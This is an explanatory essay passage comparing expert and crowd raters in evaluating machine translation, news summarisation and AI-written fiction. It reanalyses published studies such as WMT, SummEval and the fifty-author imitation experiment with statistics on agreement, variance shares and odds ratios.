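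WMT's ratings were very different. Its crowd workers ranked the only human translation they saw from Chinese last of nine. They ranked a system from the Chinese company DiDi second, while the error marking placed it second from last. In German, WMT's raters ranked one of the human translations last of ten, while the professionals placed it third. Linguists had written that version by rephrasing existing translations as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert raters prefer literal translations because these are easier to check against the original.

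Many automatic metrics for scoring translations matched the professionals' ranking of systems better than WMT's human ratings did. Anyone who had tested the metrics against the WMT ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusions about which ones worked. Narayanan later found a similar disagreement between experts and crowd workers about news summaries in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026).

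### How much of the gap is expertise?

The WMT ratings and the error marking differ in several ways besides expertise, so comparing them doesn't show that crowd workers can't judge translations. WMT collected fewer ratings, and it rated different segments for different systems. Its crowd workers compared the English with a human reference translation instead of the Chinese original, which penalises good translations that use different words from the reference. Its German raters weren't crowd workers.

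The two sets of 0–6 scores allow a fairer test, because crowd workers and professionals used the same scale and could both see the original and the whole article. One way to compare the rankings is to take every possible pair of translation sets and count how often a group of raters reversed the order given by error marking. These counts follow from the rankings that Freitag and colleagues published:

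| Ratings | English–German pairs reversed | Chinese–English pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Professional scores | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45, with one tie |
| Crowd scores | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| WMT | 16 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

For German, the crowd workers came close to the professionals' ranking, while WMT's researchers and translators, who were supposedly better qualified, did much worse. So most of the disagreement over rankings in this language pair must come from something other than the lack of professional raters, and WMT's thin and uneven coverage is a likely cause. For translation from Chinese, the crowd workers did poorly even with the better protocol, so expertise probably matters more there.

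The two groups also differed in how far apart they scored human and machine translations, which rankings don't show. On the 0–6 scale, the professionals put the best German human translation 1.21 points above the best machine, while the crowd workers put it only 0.20 above. For translations from Chinese, the professionals' gap was 0.31, and the crowd workers put a machine ahead by 0.02. The crowd workers gave almost everything about a 5. The professionals' averages are less noisy because they use three ratings per segment, but that alone wouldn't make the German gap six times as large.

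When the raters were professionals, marking errors instead of giving simple scores changed the ranking of systems very little, but it provided finer detail. On individual segments, the professionals' simple scores and error marks correlated only moderately, at about 0.5, and the simple scale poorly separated systems of similar quality. Using error marking as the standard is somewhat circular, because professional translators produced the marks and nobody had an independent list of the true errors. The standard therefore favours whatever professionals care about.

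*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's annotators with a group who had to meet stricter qualification requirements. The protocol was almost the same for both groups, who used Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler relative of MQM. The WMT annotators marked 0.65 errors per segment, and the better-qualified group marked 3.34. The paper concludes that the choice of annotators may matter more than the choice of method.

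That is plausible, but the better-qualified group also spent a median of about two and a half minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds for the WMT annotators. They may have found more errors because of their expertise or because they read more carefully. Some of the extra errors they marked may also not be real. A study could separate knowledge from effort by giving both groups the same minimum time and planting known mistakes.

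Professional time is expensive, so the number of ratings matters too. Freitag and colleagues resampled their data and estimated that a ranking close to the full result (an expected rank correlation of 0.9) needs 951 error-marked segments per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. The Chinese–English figure is larger than their whole test set for that pair, though it assumes one rater per segment instead of three. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) later used similar ratings by professionals to study how often a ranking stays the same when researchers repeat an evaluation.

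### Who rates at WMT now

WMT has moved towards professional raters and error marking. The 2022 round was the last in which raters scored translations without seeing the original text, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025).

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional annotators evaluated the competing systems, using MQM for two language pairs and ESA for the rest. In ESA, raters mark the faulty words and call each error minor or major, but they don't choose a category. They then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100. Leaving out the categories saves time but gives less information about what went wrong.

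Even so, WMT couldn't afford to have people judge every system. Thirty-six teams entered in 2025, and the organisers usually sent 18 systems per language pair to human raters. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) explains that they chose these systems mainly by automatic scores. For the others, the automatic ranking was the official result. A system whose automatic scores understated its quality could therefore be ranked without any professional reading its translations.

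For 2026, the organisers planned instead to have people evaluate all the systems except obviously bad outliers, and to sample the weaker ones less and less as ratings came in (WMT, 2026). They also introduced a contrastive version of ESA, in which raters judge several translations of the same text at once. Freitag and colleagues' results support this design, since they found that comparisons between systems are more accurate when the same people rate the same sentences. One drawback is that a translation's score may depend on the translations next to it. Hassan and colleagues had already warned against comparing raw scores across campaigns with different sets of systems.

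The 2026 evaluation was far larger than Google's. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 383 annotators, 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems. Slightly under half of the errors were classed as major. No annotator supplied more than 3.8% of the ratings, whereas each of Google's six translators supplied about a sixth for a given language pair. A larger pool limits the influence of one unusually strict or lenient person, but the organisers must check many more people's qualifications.

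## News summaries: two panels that agree internally but not with each other

In the translation studies, crowd workers and professionals gave different scores, but for German their rankings of the systems nearly matched. The two groups differ much more on news summaries. In the best-known collection of summary ratings, crowd workers agreed with one another reasonably well, but their scores were almost unrelated to the experts' scores.

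### An early warning

Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, used summaries from the 2009 Text Analysis Conference, a competition in which each system condensed ten news articles into 100 words. One of the organisers' eight experts had scored each summary from 1 to 10 for overall quality and for linguistic quality. Gillick and Liu took 44 summaries from each of eight systems and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk seven cents a summary to score them again, with two workers per summary. The evaluation cost $55 in total.

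One of the eight systems was a simple baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article and left out most of the story. Both groups gave it their highest marks for language, unsurprisingly, since a journalist had written the sentences. For overall quality, the experts ranked it sixth and the crowd workers first. Gillick and Liu concluded that the workers had trouble separating content from readability. By average score, the workers ranked the other seven systems in almost the same order as the experts did, with one neighbouring pair swapped.

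The task design may have contributed. The workers saw only two reference summaries by experts, not the ten articles. They were also warned in the instructions that scores far from other workers' average would lead to rejection, which rewards guessing how others will score.

Gillick and Liu also calculated how much of the variation in overall scores each factor could explain. Differences between systems explained 13% of the variance in the experts' scores and 5% in the workers'. Differences between raters explained 28% and 44%. (The experts weren't especially steady either. The competition happened to include 226 pairs of identical summaries, and the same expert gave both copies the same overall score in only 119 of them.)

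### SummEval's two panels

A decade later, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings on a larger scale for *SummEval*. They took 100 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, each summarised by 16 systems, which gave 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. *Coherence* is how well the sentences form an organised whole, and *consistency* is whether the article supports everything in the summary. *Fluency* is the quality of the individual sentences, and *relevance* is whether the summary includes the important content and leaves out the rest.

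The experts had studied automatic summarisation. Two had published conference papers on it, and one had written an undergraduate thesis. This is a looser definition of "expert" than one that requires experience as a newspaper editor. The crowd workers were experienced too. Each had at least 10,000 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk, an approval rate of 97% or more, and an address in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. Their pay averaged $12 an hour. Both groups received the same instructions and could read the article.

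The crowd workers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, and the experts reached 0.41 in their first round. Fabbri and colleagues then ran a second round, in which the experts could see one another's first-round scores and discuss contested cases. If one expert's score was more than two points from a colleague's while the other two were within a point of each other, that expert had to check it again. For any other gap of more than two points, all three experts re-examined the summary. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71.

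The second round presumably caught some mistakes, but it also broke the rule that raters should work independently, so the 0.71 partly measures how willing the experts were to move towards each other. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure could pull scores towards the first-round average and say they encouraged the experts to remain critical. Other researchers have copied the design. For *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), three students with experience in the field scored summaries of product reviews, then discussed every gap of two points or more until it shrank to one at most. This necessarily raised their average agreement, which went from 0.70 to 0.86. The paper cites both SummEval and Gillick and Liu as its reasons for avoiding crowd workers.

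The overall alphas don't show how agreement varies by criterion. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that the SummEval experts' alphas were 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance, while the crowd's were between 0.48 and 0.51. *Rating Roulette* interprets the crowd's similar figures across criteria as a sign of limited understanding of the task. That may be true, but agreement alone can't show it, and the crowd workers agreed with each other more than the experts did on relevance.

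When Fabbri and colleagues averaged each panel's scores and compared the averages, the correlation was close to zero. They give some examples, all from an article about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover:

| Summary | Criterion | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and complete | Coherence | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Claims that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover" | Consistency | 2.0 | 3.4 |
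| Contains the phrase "camera camera camera" | Fluency | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The crowd workers gave nearly the same scores to a good summary and two obviously faulty ones. These cases were hand-picked, though, so they can't show how often the experts were right.

### The variance-share test

Narayanan reanalysed the SummEval ratings in 2026 and asked what each panel's scores depend on. The method resembles Gillick and Liu's calculation. Suppose two systems summarise three articles, and a panel's average scores are as follows:

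| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| System B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The overall mean is 3. The squared distances of the six scores from 3 add up to 10, which is the total variation. Replacing each score with its system's mean makes A's scores all 4 and B's all 2. Each is then one point from 3, so the six squared distances add up to 6. The system therefore explains 6/10, or 60%, of the variance, a share statisticians call eta squared (η²). The same calculation with the article means gives 40%.

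A second panel might give both systems 3, 5 and 1 for the three articles. All the variance in the scores would then come from differences between articles, and none from differences between systems. If every rater on this panel gave these scores, they would agree perfectly, but their ratings would be useless for choosing between A and B.

Even if raters can't tell the systems apart, some of the variance falls between systems by chance. With 16 systems and 1,600 summaries, the expected share is 15/1,599, or about 0.9%. To test for a real effect, Narayanan shuffled the system labels 2,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data gave a share as large as the real one. The table shows the main results, with reliability calculated for the mean of three experts or five crowd workers.

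| Criterion | Reliability: experts | Reliability: crowd | Correlation between panels | Share due to system: experts | Share due to system: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 30% | 0.6% |
| Consistency | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 34% | 1.0% |
| Fluency | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 24% | 1.2% |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 18% | 1.2% |

Both panels would pass an ordinary reliability check, but the crowd's scores differ between systems no more than they would by chance. The article being summarized explains 11–16% of the variance in the crowd's scores, against about 6% expected by chance, so the crowd scored summaries of some articles higher than summaries of others, whichever system wrote them. Even if such scores are consistent, they have no value for a benchmark meant to compare systems.

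Fabbri and colleagues suspected that the workers formed a general impression of each summary and let it influence all four scores. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, likewise describe the crowd as treating the criteria almost interchangeably. Narayanan finds a milder effect, with criteria correlating on average at 0.54 for the crowd and 0.44 for the experts. This effect doesn't explain why the panels disagree. If the workers had simply judged overall quality, their overall averages should correlate strongly with the experts', but the correlation is only 0.07.

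### One judge, two verdicts

Narayanan then used the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as an LLM judge to score the same 1,600 summaries. Averaged over the four criteria, its scores correlate at 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowd's. Researchers could therefore conclude that the same judge is fairly good or useless, depending on which panel they used.

A weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowd. Across six versions of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with one dip, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The three human experts also predicted the crowd's scores no better than the largest model did.

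Researchers often blame a low correlation on noise in the human labels. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the labels' reliability to estimate what it would be without that noise. For coherence, the judge's correlation with the crowd is 0.030 and the crowd's reliability is 0.83, so the correction raises the correlation only to 0.033. Someone who had only the crowd's scores would conclude that the labels were reliable and the judge was very poor. Someone who had only the experts' scores would see the same correction raise the correlation from 0.57 to 0.64.

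The correction doesn't reveal the problem because the reliability figure comes from comparing crowd workers with one another. Anything they share counts as signal, including a habit unrelated to coherence. The variance-share test can reveal it by taking into account which system wrote each summary, a fact that doesn't depend on the raters. Every such study already has this information, so the test needs no new data.

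But passing the test doesn't make scores valid. The system explains 34% of the variance in the (log) length of summaries, so a panel that rewarded long summaries would also show a large system share. Narayanan found that removing the effect of length lowers the experts' share only from 26.5% to 26.1%, so length doesn't explain why the experts score the systems differently.

### Which panel is right?

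The two panels differed in procedure as well as background, because only the experts had a second round. That round probably explains much of the experts' final agreement. It explains the missing correlation between the panels less convincingly, since the experts revisited only the cases where their scores differed widely, and moving closer to one another wouldn't normally remove a correlation with the crowd's scores. Comparing the crowd's scores with the experts' independent first-round scores would be a better test.

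The result also comes from a single dataset. Narayanan checked 13 collections of ratings, and only SummEval allowed the whole analysis item by item. In two collections of safety ratings called DICES, several identifiable groups also rated every item, but a single model wrote all the responses, so there are no systems to compare. Haldar and colleagues point out that SummEval's systems predate current language models and made more surface errors, so the figures may not carry over to the much better summaries that people rate today.

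The experts' scores aren't ground truth either. The definition of fluency lists capitalisation errors as a fault, and the SummEval summaries are entirely in lower case, as Haldar and colleagues note. The experts still gave most systems more than 4.7 out of 5 for fluency. They evidently decided that capitals didn't matter, which is sensible but doesn't follow the instructions. Two LLM judges that Haldar and colleagues tested had negative alphas with the experts on fluency (−0.42 and −0.11), and the researchers suspect this was partly because their own rubric prohibited formatting problems.

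The crowd's median also has a negative alpha with the experts' median on fluency, at −0.39. Alpha is lower when two panels score at different levels. If one panel gives nearly everything a 5 while the other gives 3s and 4s, alpha can fall below zero even when their rankings are merely unrelated, so the negative value doesn't mean that the crowd preferred the summaries the experts disliked.

The crowd's scores are also odd. For coherence, the system and the article together explain about 13% of the variance, and a reliability of 0.83 leaves about 17% for noise, so the remaining 70% or so must come from individual summaries. The workers agreed that a system did well on one article and badly on the next, yet over 100 articles these differences cancelled out and no system came out ahead. It's hard to think of a quality that would behave like this, especially when the experts gave two of the systems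 average consistency scores below 3.5 and most of the others above 4.6.

A clerical error could produce the same pattern. If the crowd's scores had been attached to the wrong summaries of the same article, the five workers would still agree with one another and scores would still differ between articles, but the scores would have almost no relation to which system wrote the summary or to the experts' scores. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but Narayanan checked the data by reproducing each panel's published agreement, which would not detect such an error. Having new workers rate a few dozen of the summaries would be a cheap way to find out.

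Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the divergence and warns against treating it as proof that crowd workers do poor work. That caution is justified, because the analysis shows that the two sets of scores aren't interchangeable and that one of them can't rank the systems, but not that different crowd workers, with better instructions or a different task, would fail in the same way.

### Screening the workers

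One possible remedy is to hire crowd workers more selectively. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with approval rates of at least 99%. The workers studied definitions and examples of six criteria and then answered yes-or-no questions about three summaries, and the researchers compared these answers with their own. A hidden instruction checked whether workers were reading, and 62 of the 200 failed this check. Only 26 passed the whole test. Those 26 could take on about an hour of further rating, and 12 completed it. Finding each of the 12 cost about $43.

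The final task was to compare short summaries with a reference summary and score how much of the information in one also appeared in the other. Eight of the 12 screened workers finished it, with an alpha of 0.53. Among 276 unscreened workers, alpha was 0.08. Zhang and colleagues took medians of the unscreened ratings in groups of five, which raised alpha only to 0.19. On the earlier hour-long task, the screened workers had agreed with each other more than three researchers in the field did, with an alpha of 0.40 against 0.20.

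Screening clearly improved agreement among the workers, but it didn't bring them measurably closer to the experts. On 50 randomly chosen questions, the screened workers' median score had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the expert judgement. One question was how much of the sentence "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight" also appeared in a reference about a chief executive who rarely speaks to the press. The experts' median was 1, for almost nothing, while the screened workers' median was 5, for complete coverage. A separate group from CloudResearch, a service that supplies vetted workers, also had a median of 5. GPT-4 gave it a 1, and over all 50 questions its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts'.

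Zhang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.61 to 0.65 for the workers' correlation and say it is too wide to support any conclusion. That is surprisingly wide for 50 questions. A standard approximation gives about −0.25 to 0.31, which would still allow a modest relationship but not a strong one. The experts were also an imperfect standard for comparison, since their own alpha was 0.52. The screening tested whether workers could match the researchers on 18 yes-or-no answers and then whether they would keep going for an hour. Neither step taught them to judge coverage, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a separate check of correctness.

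### Hiring more of them

More raters per summary wouldn't have helped SummEval. By the Spearman–Brown formula, using 24 crowd workers instead of five would raise the reliability of their coherence scores from 0.83 to 0.96, but the expected correlation with the experts would rise only from 0.040 to 0.043.

Yet *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2020), which used 24 workers per summary, found that they matched its experts well. The study covered 50 German summaries of posts from a telephone company's customer forum. The workers had to pass a language test and a test of whether they could tell good summaries from bad ones, and the researchers discarded any answer that took less than 90 seconds. The rank correlation between the crowd's mean and the experts' was 0.73 for overall quality. Across nine criteria it ranged from 0.46, for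 the usefulness of the original posts, to 0.83, for structure and coherence. Most of the benefit of adding workers came from the first five to eight per summary.

Iskender and colleagues present this as a contrast with SummEval and with Gillick and Liu, neither of which gave workers a qualifying test. Besides screening and the number of raters, the studies differed in their experts. Here they were two master's students in linguistics, who may have been closer to ordinary readers than SummEval's researchers were, and who met in person to settle their disagreements. A follow-up, *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2021), reports that the students' kappa for overall quality was only 0.23 before the meetings and 0.64 afterwards. For avoiding repetition, it rose from −0.01 to 0.52. The crowd was therefore matching a negotiated consensus, and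 the experts' separate first ratings would have been a much less consistent standard.

The choice of summaries also made agreement easier. According to the follow-up, crowd workers had written them by copying three to five sentences from the forum, and the researchers chose 50 whose earlier ratings were spread evenly from very bad to very good. A wide spread of quality raises correlations because almost anyone can tell the extremes apart. Copied sentences are also less likely to contain invented facts, one of the errors SummEval's experts penalised.

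The follow-up does give useful evidence on how many raters are needed. Iskender and colleagues repeatedly drew three of the 24 workers at random and compared their mean scores with those of an earlier panel of three. The correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.75, depending on the draw. When they split the 24 into two groups of twelve, the groups' scores for overall quality correlated at 0.87 on average. They recommend about ten crowd workers per summary, more than three times the median panel size in Mei and colleagues' survey.

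They also had 71 people rate the 50 summaries in a laboratory, again with 24 people per summary. On nearly every criterion, the crowd matched these volunteers more closely than either group matched the experts. The online setting therefore made little difference, and the gap between the crowd and the experts probably came from training or the experts' meetings. Iskender and colleagues suggest choosing raters who resemble the eventual readers, so that ordinary users judge a summariser meant for ordinary users. This is reasonable for clarity and usefulness but works less well for factual accuracy, because readers who don't notice an invented fact are still misinformed by it.

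The German study also does not show whether a larger, screened crowd could rank competing systems, a task at which SummEval's crowd failed. Its 50 main summaries came from people, and the 27 machine summaries in the follow-up all came from one algorithm, so there were no competing systems to rank.

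## Fiction: trained writers and general readers

Raters can check a summary against its article, but a short story has no source text to check it against. Two attentive readers can prefer different stories without either making a mistake, so low agreement between raters is harder to interpret for fiction than for summaries.

Early work on machine-written stories favoured expert raters. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers to score stories on a five-point scale. Some stories were written by people and others by GPT-2, a weak language model by later standards, so the human stories should have scored higher. The teachers' scores distinguished the two kinds of story, but the workers' scores didn't, even after strict screening. The workers did better when they saw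 a machine story next to a human one, so part of their difficulty was scoring a story with nothing to compare it with. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites related evidence that crowd workers judge generated text more by its form than by its content.

### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, also compared trained writers with general readers, but used better models and always showed the texts side by side. They hired 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, three writers received 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of a passage by the author. Each wrote a version of that passage, in up to 450 words, for $75.

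Language models did the same task under two conditions. In the *prompted* condition, three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the writers. In the *fine-tuned* condition, the researchers chose 30 of the authors, all living, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each one's books, leaving out the passage to be imitated.

Readers compared one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written one or, with the original passage also in view, the one closer to the author's style. Three trained readers judged each pair on each question, along with 19 general readers in the prompted condition and 21 in the fine-tuned condition. The 516 general readers were college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited through the online platform Prolific. They were crowd workers, but the study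 used them as a sample of the reading public rather than as a cheap substitute for experts. The two groups made 10,920 judgements in total.

The trained readers were the same 28 people who had written the human excerpts. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), lists 27 of them as Master of Fine Arts (MFA) candidates and one as having a PhD in English. The "experts" were therefore mostly graduate students, although nearly all had published in literary magazines.

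### Reading the odds ratios

The study reports preferences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI excerpt 75% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the odds of choosing the human excerpt are 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, which is 9. A ratio above 1 means readers chose the AI excerpt more often, and a ratio below 1 means they chose the human excerpt more often.

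In this example, readers chose the AI excerpt three times as often as the human one, but the odds ratio is 9. When people must choose between two texts, this kind of odds ratio is the square of the ratio of the two choices' frequencies. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe trained readers' "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human text over prompted AI text, but these readers chose the human text only about two and a half times as often as the AI text. The table therefore also gives percentages, which for the prompted condition are averages over the three models.

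| Question and type of AI text | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

Every figure except the 1.06 differs significantly from an even split. The two groups judged the same pairs for prompted writing quality and reached opposite conclusions. Trained readers also chose Claude's excerpts more often than GPT-4o's, 43% of the time compared with 19%, while general readers chose them at almost the same rate, 60% and 62%.

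Fine-tuning made both groups more likely to prefer the AI's text, and trained readers went from clearly preferring the human writing on quality to modestly preferring the AI's. In the prompted condition, trained readers tended to reject excerpts that an automatic AI detector rated as machine-like, while general readers didn't. The detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between the detector's scores and the trained readers' choices.

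None of the trained readers judged their own excerpts, but they did judge the work of people with similar training. Shared taste could have inflated their preference for human writing in the prompted condition, but it can't explain why they preferred the AI's writing after fine-tuning.

Some features of the design helped the fine-tuned model. The researchers used GPT-4o to correct grammar, spelling and awkward phrasing in the model's excerpts before anyone read them, whereas a human excerpt printed in the paper still contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". The human writers were also imitating someone else's style in a short commissioned piece. The researchers left the famous authors' own passages out of the quality comparison because readers might have recognised them or found them online.

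### Careless readers or different tastes

The trained readers agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. These are the Fleiss' kappas:

| Question and type of AI text | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style, prompted | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Style, fine-tuned | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The two papers share two authors but interpret the general readers' low agreement differently. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected it because tastes in literature vary. Chakrabarty and Dhillon, who report similar values for a smaller group of 131 general readers, call them "inconsistent" and conclude that subjective tasks like this need experts.

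Random clicking can't be the whole explanation. The researchers randomised which excerpt appeared on the left, so anyone who answered without reading would have chosen the AI about half the time. When judging style, general readers chose the fine-tuned AI's excerpts 80% of the time. At most about 40% of their answers could have been random, and only if every other answer favoured the AI. These readers also distinguished between systems. When judging quality, they chose GPT-4o's prompted excerpts 62% of the time and Gemini's 50%. SummEval's crowd workers had not distinguished between systems in this way.

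But careless readers don't always choose at random. Someone who skims both excerpts and picks the smoother one could consistently favour the AI. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two excerpts of 200 to 450 words each takes roughly one and a half to three and a half minutes at an ordinary pace. The written explanations were a better safeguard. Readers had to give reasons based on the text, and the researchers checked for reasons that were generic, contradicted the choice or came from an AI tool.

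These explanations suggest that the groups valued different things. General readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. Trained readers wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images, and they often picked out the same phrase. Two of the three trained readers who judged one GPT-4o excerpt objected to its comparison of dull weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long". Wallace was famous for long sentences, so this reader had evidently paid attention but disliked the style.

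The wording of the question may have encouraged general readers to reward flow. The instructions were to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and they defined fluency as "natural and smooth writing".

The evidence therefore favours real differences in taste over pure carelessness, but it can't show how much noise remains. Researchers could estimate this by asking the same people to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later. Readers with unusual but stable tastes would mostly repeat their choices, while careless readers would often contradict themselves.

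### A precise average from people who disagree

The kappa of 0.12 implies that two general readers who judged the quality of the same fine-tuned pair made the same choice about 63% of the time, compared with 58% by chance. Yet the study estimates this group's average preference for the AI at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of only 68% to 72%.

A large opinion poll can likewise measure a 70 to 30 split accurately, even though the voters disagree with one another. In this study, 21 general readers judged each of 90 pairs, giving 1,890 judgements. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,890) = 0.0105, or about two percentage points either way for a 95% interval. The formula doesn't include kappa, which measures whether readers favour the AI on the same pairs, while the average depends only on how often they favour it overall. The trained readers agreed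 with one another much more, but they made only 270 judgements, so the interval around their 58% is wider, from 52% to 64%.

These intervals apply to the particular excerpts in the study. For conclusions about other excerpts, agreement does matter, and high agreement makes the average less certain. If three readers always make the same choice, the second and third add nothing to what the first reveals about a pair. Chakrabarty and colleagues allowed for the fact that each reader judged several pairs, but not for the fact that several readers judged each pair. A common correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × kappa, where m is the number of readers per pair:

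| Readers, fine-tuned quality | Chose AI | Published interval | Multiplier | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (21 per pair) | 70% | 68–72% | 3.4 | 66–74% |
| Trained (3 per pair) | 58% | 52–64% | 2.3 | 49–67% |

The general readers' preference remains clear, but the trained readers' interval now includes an even split. The 90 pairs also contain only 30 different AI excerpts, each compared with three human ones, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. General readers supplied 63 of the 72 judgements for each author, so the AI excerpts' win on quality for 28 of the 30 authors doesn't establish what trained readers prefer. Testing more excerpts would clarify that preference more than adding readers of the same excerpts.

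Recruiting more general readers changed one conclusion. With 131 of them, five per pair, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between trained and general readers after fine-tuning. By majority vote, trained readers preferred the AI's text on quality in 62% of pairs, and general readers in 69%. With 516 general readers, the difference between the groups became significant for both quality and style. The researchers had originally planned for 120 and had already analysed a smaller sample before reporting the larger one, which makes a false positive more likely. This hardly matters for quality, where p is about 0.00006, but the result for style (p = 0.021) is less secure.

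Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages. Random error is tiny with so many readers, but the preference is weak and the readers chose to take part.

### Reader profiles

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for patterns in individual tastes. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 raters and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary, variety of topics and changes in emotional tone. For each rater, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories the rater would score higher. They then sorted the raters into two groups according to which features most influenced each model's predictions.

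The raters fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly critics and professional writers, favored themes, sentence rhythm and emotional variation. Literature students were split between the two. The sorting used no information about the raters' backgrounds, so the match with expertise was not built into the method. Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification and that differences between readers explain much of the conflict among earlier studies.

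The share of comparisons in which raters favoured AI stories varied enormously across four of the datasets:

| Raters | Human stories written by | Favoured AI |
|---|---|---|
| 68 lay readers | Average writers | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 23.0% |
| 6 critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | 2.2% |

However, the models were compared with stronger human writers as the raters became more expert. The lay readers compared a small language model with average writers, while the last group compared larger models with *New Yorker* stories. Lay readers might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories. The same problem affects the two profiles, because each dataset had its own stories and essentially one kind of rater. A feature that varies a lot in one collection can look important to its raters simply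 because it separates those stories well.

The experiment with 50 authors avoids this problem because both groups read the same pairs. Its results support the idea that readers differ, but they also show that trained readers don't always prefer human writing.

### Whose preference should count

Some literary scholars argue that judging literature requires experience of it. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues criticise a study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which online participants preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets. About 90% of the participants seldom read poetry, and two-thirds didn't know the poet they had been assigned. Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues draw on reception theory, which holds that readers use their knowledge and culture to help create a text's meaning. They argue that inexperienced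 readers may reward a poem for being easy to read and miss its complexity and lasting value. They propose instead a 15-question form modelled on how publishers assess submissions, which they first tried with literary scholars who had doctorates.

Experts may well notice faults that take others longer to see. A cliché that hardly bothers readers in a 300-word excerpt could become tiresome over a whole novel, though an experiment with short excerpts can't test this.

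Reception theory also supports using general readers as judges, because if readers help to create meaning, so does someone who rarely reads poetry. Expert standards also change. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl's account of how American writing programmes moved from "show, don't tell" to "find your voice". Twenty-eight writers aged 25 to 35 from such programmes may agree partly because they learned the same rules. They don't always apply those rules. One writer, after learning that they had preferred AI excerpts, admitted to "looking primarily for just readability", as many general readers had.

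The alternative is to ask the audience a text is meant for. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider general readers closer to the book-buying public. This matters for their legal question because American courts weigh harm to an author's market when deciding whether copying is fair use, and a book can lose sales to an imitation that critics dislike.

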